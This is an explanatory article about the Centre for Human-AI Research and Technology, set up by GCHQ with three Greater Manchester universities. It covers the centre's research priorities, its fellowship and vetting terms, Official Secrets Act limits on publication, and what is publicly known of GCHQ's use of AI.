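# The Centre for Human-AI Research and Technology (CHART), set up by GCHQ and three Greater Manchester universities

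## What is the Centre for Human-AI Research and Technology?

The Centre for Human-AI Research and Technology (CHART) is a British research centre for studying how people and artificial intelligence (AI) can work together in government and national security. GCHQ, the UK's intelligence, security and cyber agency, announced the centre on 23 November 2026 jointly with three universities in Greater Manchester: the University of Manchester, Manchester Metropolitan University and the University of Salford. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI and data science, is also a partner.

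The partners want to find out how the UK government can adopt AI responsibly and quickly while keeping people central to decisions. The University of Manchester's announcement, *GCHQ and Greater Manchester universities launch major new human-AI research centre* (2026), describes a wider ambition that includes the future of work in general. The centre has published no findings yet, though researchers elsewhere have studied most of its questions for years.

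That aim involves a tension between saving time and keeping people in control of decisions. Officials are usually given an AI system because material arrives faster than they can read it. If they check every output as carefully as they would have read the original material, they lose most of the time saved. If they check much less, they make the decision mostly in name. An arrangement in between may well save time and still give them a real say, but what that arrangement is depends on facts about people and AI systems that researchers have to measure.

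### GCHQ and the work of an analyst

GCHQ (Government Communications Headquarters) specialises in signals intelligence, which means collecting and interpreting communications and other electronic signals. It works alongside MI5, the domestic security service, and MI6, which gathers intelligence abroad. Its job advert *NCSC AI Security Architect* (2026) lists terrorism, cyber-attacks and espionage as the threats GCHQ protects the country from. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's lead authority on cyber security, is part of GCHQ. In *Pioneering a New National Security*, GCHQ says it believes AI will be at the heart of its future.

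An intelligence analyst turns collected information into assessments for decision-makers. The University of Warwick's *New research consortium will use AI to support national security analysts* (2025) describes why this is hard. The datasets are vast and uncertain, mistakes have serious consequences, and there is rarely enough time or staff. Analysts have to choose what to look at first and whether to wait for more intelligence, knowing that the delay may add to the danger. They also have to be able to defend their assessments by showing how the conclusions follow from the evidence.

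Suppose an official asks whether a hostile group is preparing an attack, and the analyst has forty thousand intercepted messages in a language she reads slowly. An AI system translates the messages and picks out the twelve it ranks as most likely to be important. She reads those twelve and finds nothing alarming. Whether she can now answer "probably not" depends on what is in the other 39,988, which she will not have time to read.

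The case is invented, but people are building similar tools. The Warwick notice describes AiTASHA, a £1 million project that the Alan Turing Institute, Warwick and several other universities are carrying out with government defence and security partners. The researchers intend to build AI that recommends which existing data to review first and which new data would be worth acquiring. They describe the tools as a complement to analysts, not a replacement for them. The analyst still makes the assessment, but a ranking like this strongly influences which evidence the assessment can rest on.

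The centre's approach is usually called "human-centred", a term that can be rather vague. *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a short guide from Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, gives it a workable meaning. It says designers should make the technology fit people rather than make people work in ways that put the technology first. This principle doesn't tell designers which arrangements fit people best, and the centre's priorities are mostly about that question.

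### The five research priorities

The partners have set five priorities for the centre:

- Trust: how far people should rely on an AI system, and how they can tell when they should not.
- Understandable AI: how a system can present reasons for its output that the user is able to follow and check.
- Shared understanding: how a person and an AI system working on the same task can keep to a common picture of its goal.
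- Human control and accountability: which decisions a person must take, and who answers for them when they go wrong.
- Support for the workforce: how staff can keep and develop their skills as AI takes over parts of their work.

All of these come up with the forty thousand messages. The analyst needs to know how often the ranking misses something that matters, not just that the system is generally "good". A reason for each message's place in the list might help her, but only if it reflects how the system produced the ranking. The system may have favoured messages that mention weapons when she was interested in money and travel. If she reports that an attack is unlikely and one follows, investigators will want to know whether the fault was hers, her manager's, or the software buyer's. And if she and her colleagues work from ranked lists for five years, there may be no one left in the office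 who can find the important message unaided.

The priorities also depend on one another. Explanations are useful largely because they help people decide when to rely on an AI's output, so research on understandable AI should measure reliance too. Holding an analyst to account is fair only if she had the time, information and skill to disagree with the system. If a centre gave each priority to a separate group of specialists, it could easily end up with five sets of results that don't fit together. This interdependence is probably the best argument for having one centre for all five, and it is also a reason to involve psychologists, lawyers and social scientists as well as computer scientists.

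### Why Manchester?

GCHQ's headquarters are in Cheltenham, in the south-west of England, but the agency also has an office in Manchester and recruits AI staff for it. The *NCSC AI Security Architect* advert, from July 2026, was for a post there. When the University of Manchester (2021) announced an earlier partnership with GCHQ, it described the partnership as part of a North West "cyber corridor". The corridor includes the headquarters of the National Cyber Force at Samlesbury in Lancashire. The force carries out the UK's cyber operations, with staff from GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence, MI6 and Dstl under one command.

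Regional growth is another reason. British governments have long wanted to spread skilled technical jobs beyond London and the south-east, and Greater Manchester has been getting AI funding for that reason. In *Salford joins £12.8 million partnership to drive responsible AI adoption* (June 2026), the University of Salford described a project to help small and medium-sized companies across Greater Manchester adopt AI securely. Manchester, Manchester Metropolitan and Lancaster universities are also in the project.

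Manchester already had relevant research. The University of Manchester's *£4.7 million investment in AI and trust capability* (2024) set out plans to recruit six lecturers, six postdoctoral researchers and six PhD students to work on AI, trust and society. The university put in £2.73 million from a central fund, and its Faculty of Humanities added £2 million. Trust is first on the new centre's list of priorities, so this group looks like an obvious source of staff, or at least advice.

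### The 2021 partnership

The most direct reason for choosing Manchester is that GCHQ had been working with these universities for five years. In December 2021 it formed what is now the North West Partnership for Security and Trust with Manchester, Manchester Metropolitan, Salford and Lancaster universities. The partnership began as a pilot. Until then, the intelligence services had kept all the research they wrote within national security circles. Under the partnership, GCHQ would publish its own research jointly with universities for the first time.

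GCHQ's head of outreach for the north-west, whom the agency identified only as Simon C, explained the change to Times Higher Education in *GCHQ forms first research partnership with UK universities* (2021). He argued that technology was changing too quickly for an organisation with limited staff to go on "solving problems in-house behind the metaphorical barbed wire", though some of the agency's work would stay secret. He also hoped that contact with universities would help GCHQ recruit students of linguistics and criminology as well as mathematicians and programmers.

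GCHQ's 2021 partnership was unusual in taking on whole universities because they were near, whatever their specialities. A year earlier, GCHQ had funded five individual academics through a fellowship programme. Its National Cyber Security Centre, with a research council, had recognised 19 universities for their strength in cyber security research. The universities' own notices differ a little on the partnership's subjects. Manchester and the University of Salford listed technology, behavioural sciences and criminology, while Lancaster University's *GCHQ announces new academic partnership with universities* included machine learning and linguistics.

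The N8 Research Partnership's *The North West Partnership for Security and Trust*, a page from a group of universities in the north of England, describes what the partners have done since. Their research has had three main subjects:

- Digital sustainability, which includes balancing the benefits of machine learning against the energy it uses, and helping communities cope with failures of digital infrastructure.
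- The security of AI, which includes weaknesses in AI technologies at every stage of their life, and work towards a tool that finds and repairs errors in AI code automatically.
- The future of interlinked computing, a forecast of what AI, mixed reality and constant connectivity might lead to over 15 years.

The partners have also run two seminar series for GCHQ staff, on topics including quantum computing, disinformation and ethical machine reasoning. For students, they have run events on subjects such as the use of language skills in government.

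None of the three research subjects is mainly about how people work with AI systems. The second comes closest, but it concerns faults in the software, and even a flawless AI system could mislead an analyst who misunderstood its purpose. The new centre therefore adds a subject to the partnership's work. GCHQ is again working with nearby universities, but this time the collaboration has a name, a single subject and a list of five priorities. That should make the centre easier to judge than a general partnership, since in a few years anyone can check what it has found out about each priority.

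Lancaster is not among the three universities in the 2026 announcement, though the N8 page still lists it as a member of the older partnership. The partners have given no reason. The most likely explanation is geography, since Lancaster is in Lancashire and the new centre belongs to Greater Manchester. The omission is still slightly odd, because the cyber corridor runs into Lancashire and Lancaster's 2021 notice was the one that mentioned machine learning.

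### The Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security

Danielle George has been the government's Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security since April 2025. She is also a professor of radio frequency engineering at the University of Manchester, one of the centre's host universities. She is a former president of the Institution of Engineering and Technology and gave the Royal Institution's Christmas Lectures in 2014. According to the Cabinet Office's *Professor Danielle George CBE*, the adviser gives independent scientific advice on national security issues and works with other departments' chief scientific advisers on matters that involve more than one department.

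She is on secondment from Manchester, which remains her home institution. The University of Manchester's *Professor Dan George to take up GCHQ role* (2025) gave the term as three years from 1 April 2025, with one day a week kept for the university. That day goes to flexible and online learning, which is unrelated to national security. British departments often borrow their chief scientific advisers from universities, which gives them advisers who know what academics can do and what they will accept. But it also means that the person who gives the government independent advice on security science has a continuing tie to a university that is now GCHQ's partner in a research centre. That seems a familiar and manageable problem, though it is a reason to want people from outside the partnership to judge the centre's work.

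### The Alan Turing Institute's turn to defence and security

Events since 2025 help explain the part that the Alan Turing Institute, in London, plays in the centre. The institute was founded in 2015 as a national institute for data science (The Alan Turing Institute, 2023). In its 2023 strategy, Adrian Smith, then its chief executive, wrote of directing AI at "some of the thorniest challenges we face as a society". Its broad remit included health and environmental sustainability as well as defence and security.

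In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to the institute asking for a narrower, coherent programme of work. Computer Weekly reported that he wanted it to further the government's ambitions in defence, national security and "sovereign" capability, meaning technology that the UK controls itself. The government was in a strong position to ask, as it had announced £100 million for the institute the year before. By mid-August the institute had agreed to do more defence and security work, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure* (2025). Its chief executive, Jean Innes, stepped down in September.

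UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that funds much of British science, then reviewed the institute and published the result in 2026 in *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. The panel found clear evidence of scientific excellence, but concluded that the institute's strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". It recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core, along with better governance and the return of outside scientific scrutiny. UKRI committed to helping the institute draw up a plan by September 2026, which independent assessors would examine.

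The Alan Turing Institute's own pages show how much its focus has changed. In April 2026 it set up a research centre called AI for Data-Driven Advantage, which a job advert says will provide research and advice on "responsible, resilient and effective AI for Defence" (The Alan Turing Institute, 2026). Its entry for London Tech Week in June, *The Alan Turing Institute*, lists defence, national security, critical national infrastructure, and environment and sustainability as the fields it now concentrates on. The environment remains from its earlier remit, but health is not listed.

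The new chief executive is George Williamson, who used to run the government unit that makes gadgets for the intelligence agencies. Stan (2026), in *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*, reported his view that the UK should not depend solely on AI systems it cannot inspect or control. In June 2026, for example, the US government temporarily blocked foreign access to the best models of Anthropic, an American AI company. Such a loss of access matters for a centre that studies people and AI together, because much of what an analyst learns about when to rely on a system is specific to that system. If another model replaces it, some of that knowledge will be out of date, and nobody can be sure in advance how much.

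So the institute brings relevant projects to the new centre, including AiTASHA, and has a strong need to show results in national security. That need gives it a reason to take the centre seriously, but may also lead it to favour quick demonstrations of useful tools over slow studies of whether people use them well.

### What the partners have not announced

The partners launched the centre without announcing a budget, director, address or timetable. New research centres often settle these details late, so the gaps are not evidence of a problem, but they make it hard to tell how big the centre will be.

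The government was more open about funding when it launched the Laboratory for AI Security Research in 2024, with GCHQ and the Turing Institute among the partners. Government Technology's *New Laboratory for AI Security Research* put the first round of public funding at £8.22 million. AiTASHA has about an eighth of that. With a budget the size of AiTASHA's, CHART could pay for a small team for a few years, which might be enough for good experiments on one or two of its priorities. Covering all five properly, with working analysts as participants, would take much more money.

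The best available indication of the centre's scale is a University of Manchester advert from August 2026, *Research Fellowship in Human AI-Teaming*. It is for up to three government-supported fellowships at the same three universities, initially until March 2028. George's secondment is due to end at the same time, though this may mean very little because the government's financial year also ends in March. If the first round of work does stop then, the centre will have had about sixteen months from its announcement, which is short for any study of how people's skills change.

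## Who may do the research, and what may be published?

The University of Manchester's fellowship advert of August 2026 is the best public guide to the terms on which academics may work for the centre. The three posts are full-time, at £37,694 to £46,049 a year, and the university may extend them beyond March 2028. Applicants needed a PhD, or a submitted thesis, and expertise in behavioural science, AI or machine learning. They had 26 days to apply, until 31 August 2026.

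The advert mentions only "the UK Government", not the centre or GCHQ, so the link is an inference, though it seems a fairly safe one. The same three universities host the fellowships, the subject is the same, and the government sponsor works in national security. An earlier advert, University of Manchester's *Research Associate* from April 2025, strengthens the inference. It was for a one-year fellowship on resilience and wellbeing at work, and it named GCHQ as the partner. Both adverts give the same email address for enquiries and offer mentors from the university and the government.

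### The terms of the fellowships

Applicants had to submit a short research proposal. Successful applicants must then revise it with government colleagues so that it addresses the government's priorities and suits national security work. This is fairly normal for commissioned research, but it lets the sponsor influence the questions as well as the answers, and outsiders will never see the questions dropped at this stage.

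The university expects fellows to publish in academic journals, "subject to approval from the government sponsor". Some of their work may be classified, in which case only the government and its partner organisations will see it. The advert doesn't specify the grounds on which the sponsor may refuse a paper, how long it may take to decide, or whether a fellow can appeal. The contracts may well cover all this, but applicants would want to know it before deciding whether to apply.

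Fellows will be based at one of the three universities and must be in Manchester several days a week. Their university and government mentors will work together to give consistent advice. This should prevent contradictory instructions, but a fellow in a dispute with the sponsor might prefer a mentor who was free to disagree.

### Security clearance

Fellows must be eligible for Enhanced Security Clearance (eSC) and willing to apply for it, and the university would prefer them to have Enhanced Developed Vetting (eDV). According to the government's guidance, *National security vetting*, people with eSC can regularly use SECRET material and occasionally see TOP SECRET material under controls. Developed Vetting is the usual level for frequent, uncontrolled access to TOP SECRET material, and eDV is for a very small number of posts that need more assurance than that. Only a few sponsors can request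 eDV, and they need a prior agreement with the Cabinet Office and the government's vetting agency. This restriction is also consistent with the sponsor being an intelligence agency.

For eSC, officials check an applicant's identity, employment history, criminal record, credit history and any record MI5 holds. They also review the applicant's finances, including those shared with a partner, and interview the applicant in detail. For eDV, they interview the applicant's supervisor and referees as well. *EDV*, the guide for eDV applicants, says the applicant's interview may take several hours and will cover health, friendships, alcohol and drugs, sexual history and beliefs. It also says that some people find this distressing. Applicants who refuse the interview can't have the clearance or the job.

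UK nationals living in the UK will normally be eligible. The advert doesn't exclude others, but people who have recently lived abroad may have difficulty because officials need records they can check. *Do I need to meet any specific eligibility criteria to apply?* (Senedd, 2020), a page for job applicants at the Welsh Parliament, explains that a lack of UK residence is not necessarily a bar, provided the checks produce enough information for a decision.

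Vetting also takes time. For a comparable academic fellowship at the Foreign Office, FCDO's *SRF Cohort Technology Geopolitics Information* (2026) gives a usual wait of four to eight months and says the department will withdraw the offer if clearance fails. If Manchester made its offers at the start of October 2026 and vetting took as long, fellows would get clearance between February and June 2027, with ten to fourteen months left before their posts were due to end. They could perhaps do open work while they waited, though the advert doesn't promise this. A fellow who later loses clearance may also lose the job.

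### What the Official Secrets Act forbids

According to the advert, clearance makes fellows subject to the Official Secrets Act. The *Official Secrets Act 1989* has a stricter rule for some people than for others.

The stricter rule applies to members of the intelligence services and to anyone a minister has notified in writing. They commit an offence if they disclose, without lawful authority, any information about security or intelligence that they gained through that work. Prosecutors don't have to show that the disclosure did harm. A minister can notify people whose work is connected with the services if the minister thinks national security requires it. The notice lasts five years and can be renewed, but people must keep what they learned under it secret even after it ends.

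Government contractors, including people employed to provide services to an intelligence agency, commit an offence only if the disclosure is damaging, but a disclosure counts as damaging if the information belongs to a class whose release would be likely to damage the services' work. A fellow would probably count as a contractor at least. It is unclear from the advert whether ministers will also notify fellows.

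Suppose a fellow learns that one team of analysts overrules its AI system in about a third of cases, and she mentions the figure at a university seminar. If a minister has notified her, she has probably committed an offence, even if the figure is useless to any hostile state. If she is only a contractor, prosecutors would have to show that the disclosure was damaging as the Act defines it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, a fine or both. In England and Wales, such a prosecution needs the Attorney General's consent.

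The sponsor's approval therefore matters legally as well as contractually, because a fellow cannot lawfully publish anything learned inside an agency without official permission. The Act may also apply more widely, because it defines "security or intelligence" to include work done in support of the services. That arguably includes an experiment on student volunteers, paid for by GCHQ and designed to help its analysts. The advert also mentions restrictions on travel to certain countries. These presumably come from the conditions of clearance, since the 1989 Act contains no travel rules.

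The Official Secrets Act has no public interest defence, so a person who leaks information can't escape conviction by proving that the public needed to know it. The Law Commission, an independent body that recommends legal reforms in England and Wales, proposed such a defence in *Protection of Official Data* (2020) for anyone charged with an unauthorised disclosure under the Act. It also proposed an independent commissioner to investigate concerns about wrongdoing. Dearden's article for The Independent, *Public interest defence must be created for leakers violating Official Secrets Act*, reported the proposal and confirmed that no such defence existed at the time.

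Parliament has since replaced much of the older law on spying with the National Security Act 2023. But according to a UK Parliament document on the bill, it would not substantively amend the 1989 Act, and in April 2026 that Act still had no such defence. Not all of the Law Commission's proposals would have helped researchers. The Commission also wanted to replace the requirement to prove damage when contractors leak with a requirement to prove a culpable state of mind.

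A fellow who thought an AI system was dangerously misleading analysts could still report it to her government mentor or to the sponsor. If they did nothing, there would be no independent commissioner like the one proposed for her to go to, and she would risk prosecution if she went to a newspaper.

### How other UK arrangements compare

The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) is the institution most closely related to the centre, since GCHQ and the Alan Turing Institute belong to both. Ministers announced it at a NATO conference in November 2024. Sims's *Government signposts all-new Laboratory for AI Security Research* lists its other partners as the Foreign Office, the technology department, the National Cyber Security Centre, Dstl, the AI Safety Institute, the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and Plexal, an innovation company. The government's Integrated Security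 Fund provided the first £8.22 million (LASR, 2024), and ministers hoped companies would add to it.

LASR's researchers study attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in those systems, rather than the people who use them. Its 2026 calls for proposals covered the AI supply chain (the ready-made models and other parts that developers build on), the computing infrastructure behind AI, and the security of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. At the start, the University of Oxford's cyber security policy centre studied supply chains and national preparedness, and the university planned to support ten doctoral students across five science departments. Those students alone would be more than three times as many junior researchers as the Manchester fellowships provide for.

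Neither Oxford's notice nor LASR's launch notice mentions vetting or government approval of papers, though the contracts may still require either. It is also hard to judge how much LASR has published. In May 2026 its home page had a "latest findings" heading with no findings under it, and Latin filler text where details of research opportunities should have been. The website may only have been unfinished, and Oxford's students may be publishing through the usual journals and conferences. Still, eighteen months after the launch, a visitor to the home page could not learn what the £8.22 million of public money had produced. The Manchester partners could easily do better by keeping a public list of papers from the start.

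A government scheme for individual researchers is a closer comparison for CHART's fellowships. The Government Office for Science funds postdoctoral fellowships on topics that security bodies, including GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre, choose each year. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *UK Intelligence Community Postdoctoral Research Fellowships 2026* limits the scheme to unclassified basic research. Citizens of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the European Economic Area and a few other European states can apply, and most need only a basic security check based on their name, date of birth, nationality and address. Full vetting is occasionally required.

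Fellows on that scheme also have a government adviser, who keeps the research in line with the chosen topic, and an adviser who is a Fellow of the Academy, who gives independent advice and monitors progress. This looks better than Manchester's paired mentors, at least for a fellow who falls out with the sponsor.

Under the scheme, the Academy pays 80% of the full cost of a fellow, including overheads, up to £250,000 over two years. Three fellows funded at that maximum would cost about £470,000 a year in total. If the Manchester fellowships are the centre's entire first round of research, it is starting much smaller than LASR did.

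Manchester's clearance requirement is high even for research on people and AI in national security. The University of Southampton advertised for a researcher to develop a model of human-AI teaming for AiTASHA, the Turing-led project on tools for analysts. A post that appears to be the same one, listed in Jobright's *Research Fellow jobs in United States*, required only a Security Check, the level below eSC, and was open to anyone who had lived in the UK for five years. So the subject doesn't seem to require eSC or eDV. Manchester more likely requires them because the sponsor wants fellows to enter its buildings, use its systems or watch its staff at work.

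### Can the sponsor hold back unwelcome results?

No academic, trade union or student group appears to have taken a public position on the centre or its fellowships. The Law Commission comes closest to being a named critic of these terms, but it criticises the Act rather than the centre. The well-known general objections to research that a sponsor can keep secret also apply here.

The most serious risk is that the sponsor could approve the favourable papers and block the others. Suppose fellows complete ten studies, each of a different AI tool, and find that six tools help analysts and four make them perform worse. If the sponsor approves all six favourable papers but only one unfavourable one, readers will see six successes out of seven instead of six out of ten, even if every published paper is accurate.

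This could happen without any bad faith. A paper showing that analysts miss a certain kind of message when software ranks it low would embarrass the agency, but it would also help hostile groups hide their messages. The findings that other users of AI most need may therefore be the ones with the strongest case for secrecy.

GCHQ has its own reasons to let researchers publish. When it began the 2021 partnership, its regional head of outreach argued that a small staff could no longer solve every problem in secret. The 2025 fellowship required internal reports and an article good enough for the Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of university research. In October 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre used its blog to introduce a chapter on AI in its research problem book, a public collection of problems for researchers. In one version of the fellowship advert, the University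 of Manchester promised staff the freedom "within the law" to explore unpopular topics.

All this is decent evidence that GCHQ wants some of the work made public. It is weaker evidence that unwelcome results will be published, since an agency can be open about its problems and still be selective about which answers it releases. The free speech pledge doesn't help much, because the law it defers to includes the Official Secrets Act. A better safeguard would be for the partners to publish each year how many papers fellows had submitted for approval and how many the sponsor had refused. That would show readers how much was missing without revealing any secrets. The partners have not announced any such plan.

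### Whom does vetting keep out?

Vetting reduces an already small pool of candidates. Candidates need the right PhD and must either live in the UK or have a history that can be checked. They must also be willing to work in Manchester for under £47,000 and to answer vetting questions about their sex lives. The Intelligence Community fellowships are open to far more people, though they also exclude citizens of India, China and most other countries.

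Vetting may also produce a group of fellows more sympathetic to the sponsor than their field as a whole, because researchers who distrust intelligence agencies are less likely to apply to work for one. This would matter more for a study of who should be held responsible for an AI system's mistakes than for a study of how quickly people read a graph.

The reply is that fellows can't study real analysts without seeing some of what analysts see. Hostile states are also a real threat. *Alan Turing Institute warns of security risk to AI research* (Say) reports the institute's warning that they may target British AI research through espionage, theft and dishonest collaboration. In September 2026 MI5 issued a rare public alert warning universities that research funded through a Chinese body called CGTRI could help Chinese espionage (IBTimes UK, *MI5 Issues Rare Public Alert to Stop Chinese Intelligence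 Benefiting From UK*, 2026).

These warnings support some precautions better than others. MI5's alert was about funders and collaborations, which universities can check without asking every researcher about friends and beliefs. The case for vetting is strong for a fellow who sits beside analysts, but much weaker for someone who designs an experiment with invented messages and student volunteers. The partners could require clearance only for the first kind of work. The advert doesn't rule out uncleared collaborators, but it requires every fellow to be ready for vetting, whatever the project.

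### How can anyone check secret findings?

Researchers outside government can't repeat an experiment if they don't know the task, the AI system or the results. This is a particular problem in research on people and AI, where a result may depend on small details such as the wording of an instruction or how often the system is wrong. A mistake in a classified report could affect how hundreds of analysts work, and few people would be able to notice it.

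Access to analysts is a good reason to accept some of this. Most academics can only recruit students or online volunteers, who may rely on an AI system differently from an experienced analyst whose professional reputation is at stake. If the fellows can test working analysts on realistic tasks, they will get evidence that is very hard to get any other way, although it is also the evidence outsiders are least likely to be able to check.

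Fellows could reduce the problem by running the same experiment twice, once with analysts and secret material and once with volunteers and a public imitation of the task. They could publish the second version in full, and other universities could repeat it. If the sponsor then let them say only whether the analysts' results pointed the same way, readers would learn a good deal without seeing anything secret. A second cleared team with no stake in the first team's result could repeat the classified half inside government. That would cost more and, with only three fellows, would probably need people from elsewhere.

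## What does GCHQ use AI for?

GCHQ uses AI to translate foreign languages, search large amounts of data and improve its algorithms, according to its director, Anne Keast-Butler. She was giving the agency's first annual lecture, at Bletchley Park on 27 May 2026, and the full text is in ThePrint's *Russia scaling up 'hybrid activity' against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026). She said that GCHQ had worked with machine learning for decades and was now building "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general models, deeper into its operations. She also announced a blueprint for a national cyber defence system that would use AI agents.

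GCHQ has published little else about how it uses AI now. Keast-Butler covered translation, searching and algorithms in a single sentence, without naming a language or supplier or giving an error rate. "Enhancing algorithms" could mean anything from tidying old code to developing new mathematics. Outsiders who want to know more have to combine that sentence with GCHQ's older papers and the research it funds, and they still have to guess a fair amount.

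### From an intercepted email to a minister's desk

Keast-Butler said that GCHQ was disrupting Russian attempts to smuggle Western technology. To take an invented example, a freight agent abroad might email a colleague that "the washing machine parts" will now travel through a new firm in a third country, when the parts are really electronics for guiding missiles and the firm exists to get round export controls.

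The National Security Council, which the prime minister chairs, and the Joint Intelligence Committee set GCHQ's priorities, as GCHQ explained in its 2021 paper on the ethics of AI. Before GCHQ can intercept an email, a secretary of state must authorise a warrant and an independent judicial commissioner must approve it. The interception must also be necessary and proportionate. AI could help GCHQ decide what to collect by estimating which new source of data is most likely to answer a question. No public evidence shows GCHQ using AI this way, though the AiTASHA researchers are working on the idea.

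The email arrives among a great many others, so software has to pick out the few that people will read. One method, supervised learning, starts with old messages that analysts have marked as useful or useless. The software adjusts its calculations until its predictions match the marks, and developers then test it on marked messages it hasn't processed before. If its predictions are accurate, it can rank new messages by how useful they are likely to be. Other software works without marked messages, looking for anything unusual, such as a small firm whose shipments suddenly double. An analyst can also use a large language model to search by describing in a sentence what she wants to find.

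GCHQ has been fairly open about this filtering step. Keast-Butler said AI was helping it "find needles in haystacks faster than ever before". In an earlier essay for about:intel, a website for debate about intelligence, GCHQ gave sorting seized media for child abuse material as an example of a task that suits AI. It wrote that AI is typically much faster than people at such well-defined tasks, and often more accurate. The freight agent's email is a harder case because it appears to be about washing machines.

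If the email gets through the filter, AI can translate it in seconds. GCHQ confirms that it uses AI for translation, but has not said how often a human linguist checks the result. A flawless translation would still read "washing machine parts". A linguist who knew how freight agents normally write might notice that the phrase was odd, so an agency that relied on machine translation alone could miss the clue.

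An analyst who reads the email will want to know who owns the new firm, who pays it and what it has shipped before. AI can match names across records, map which companies deal with one another and summarise long files. GCHQ predicted in 2021 that AI could help it map trafficking networks and follow complicated chains of payments, but Keast-Butler mentioned neither use in 2026. GCHQ's analysts probably use AI at least for summaries, since so many ordinary offices do.

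GCHQ's report on the firm then goes to people who weigh it against other sources. Some of the questions they answer are what Dstl calls puzzles, which have definite answers that more information can supply, such as whether this shipment contains guidance parts. Whether Russia's arms industry will still depend on Western parts in ten years is a mystery in Dstl's terms, because analysts can only make predictions about it. Dstl found it easier to design AI for structured methods of analysis than for an experienced analyst's intuition. Some analysts said working with AI felt like "baby-sitting a narrow-minded genius".

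GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which supports the government's central intelligence assessments, commissioned a study of how AI should affect what reaches ministers. Researchers from the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) spent seven months with officials in 2023 and 2024. In the foreword to the resulting report, *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* (CETaS, 2024), the sponsors warned of "drowning in data" but added that questions of bias and reliability apply to AI just as they do to traditional sources. According to Government Transformation's *AI pivotal for national security decisions*, the study found that decision-makers still needed clearer communication and that staff needed more guidance.

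By the time a minister reads that the firm is "probably" a front for smugglers, AI may have chosen the email, translated it and linked the firm to its owners. The minister can't tell from "probably" how much of the doubt comes from each step. Labelling AI-enriched intelligence might help, but CETaS defines it as any insight that comes partly or wholly from machine learning or generative AI, which would include a report that rests on one machine translation. If GCHQ translates most of its foreign material with AI, nearly every report on that material would carry the label, and ministers would soon stop noticing it.

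### Cyber defence by AI agents

Cyber defence software often has to act faster than an analyst could. Keast-Butler said GCHQ had spent the past few months on a blueprint for a national capability that would build AI agents into "machine speed cyber defence". DIGIT reported that the agents would detect threats to critical infrastructure such as telecoms and airlines, and that the system might be running within five years.

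Some coverage made the project sound further along than it was. CyberScoop's *UK spy chief labels AI 'unstoppable force'* described defensive capabilities that GCHQ had spent months developing, but Keast-Butler had spoken only of a blueprint. The Stack noted that she gave few details and that GCHQ had not replied to its email before publication.

It is therefore unclear whether the agents would only raise alarms or would also block traffic and disconnect machines by themselves. A false alarm wastes an hour of somebody's time, but an agent that wrongly disconnects a telephone exchange causes some of the disruption an attacker would want.

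### What GCHQ promised in 2021

GCHQ had left room for automatic cyber defence five years earlier, in *Pioneering a New National Security*, which it released on 25 February 2021. At that time GCHQ wrote mainly about what AI might do for it, and gave four groups of examples:

- Cyber attacks: recognising malicious software from patterns of activity on networks, and tracing it to its source.
- Child sexual abuse: finding signs of grooming in chat rooms, following offenders who use several accounts, and sparing analysts from some of the most disturbing material.
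- Trafficking: mapping criminal networks, following their money and predicting when illegal cargoes will arrive.
- Foreign disinformation: checking claims against trusted sources, detecting faked video and audio, and finding the organisations behind false accounts.

GCHQ also promised that AI would collect information and flag what seemed important, and a human analyst would review it before anyone acted. GCHQ called this "augmented intelligence". The idea came partly from *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security*, an independent study that GCHQ had commissioned from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank. ITPro's *UK spies need AI to counter cyber threats, says GCHQ report* reported that the RUSI researchers didn't consider AI a sufficient alternative to human judgement. They also had doubts about systems that try to predict how individuals will behave.

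The promise had an exception for cyber defence, because few analysts would want a firewall to wait for human approval before responding. The promise also depended partly on the limits of the technology. GCHQ wrote that AI was "not yet sophisticated enough to be trusted to make independent decisions" on the basis of its findings about people. In 2021 GCHQ could fairly say that AI coped only with narrowly defined problems. AI agents now complete long and varied tasks, so this reason for keeping a person in charge is weaker, although there are others.

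Keast-Butler didn't repeat the promise in her lecture, saying only that GCHQ was using AI "responsibly and ethically". One short passage in a speech is poor evidence that the policy has changed, but GCHQ could easily say whether the promise still stands. An answer would be useful before CHART's researchers begin studying human control.

A critic writing for about:intel welcomed GCHQ's openness in 2021 but thought it had offered a vague ethical approach instead of a concrete one based on human rights. That seems true of much of the paper, which includes a good deal on values and a "mix of minds". The promise that an analyst will review the output is fairly concrete, but outsiders can't check whether GCHQ keeps it.

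### What Privacy International inferred

Privacy International, a British campaign group, spent about a year trying to find out what UK intelligence agencies do with AI. It published its conclusions on 3 November 2026 in *Artifical Intelligence Agencies*. It judged that the agencies were probably using AI to summarise and translate documents, find important information in a "sea of data", judge the feelings people express in text, and build profiles of individuals. A companion article, *What are the dangers of Intelligence Agencies using AI tools for surveillance?*, added three uses to this list: mapping relationships, predicting people's movements and identifying targets. The group also thinks that private companies probably supply some of the software and that the law leaves serious gaps.

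The researchers could only infer how GCHQ probably uses AI, because nobody can use freedom of information law to get documents from the UK's intelligence agencies. They collected public statements by the directors of GCHQ and MI6. They also looked at how British police forces use AI, about which more is known, and inferred that the agencies might be doing something similar on a larger scale. Finally, they extrapolated from intelligence agencies in other countries.

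This method can show that a tool exists, that organisations with similar work find it useful, and that a British agency would have a motive to use it, but not whether GCHQ itself uses the tool, how often it is wrong or whether anyone checks its output. The inference from the police could also be wrong in either direction. GCHQ may well be ahead of the police, because it has more data and more people who can build software. But its work on highly secret systems may hold it back, because an outside company's product can't simply be plugged into them.

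GCHQ certainly uses AI for translation and searching, since its director confirmed both in a lecture. Privacy International agrees, but it relied on the same lecture, so its agreement isn't further evidence. GCHQ very likely uses AI to write summaries, and likely uses it to map relationships, which it foresaw doing in 2021. There is less evidence that it uses AI to predict people's movements or pick out targets. GCHQ has expressed caution about AI in these two areas, and they are where other countries' laws and practices may differ most from Britain's.

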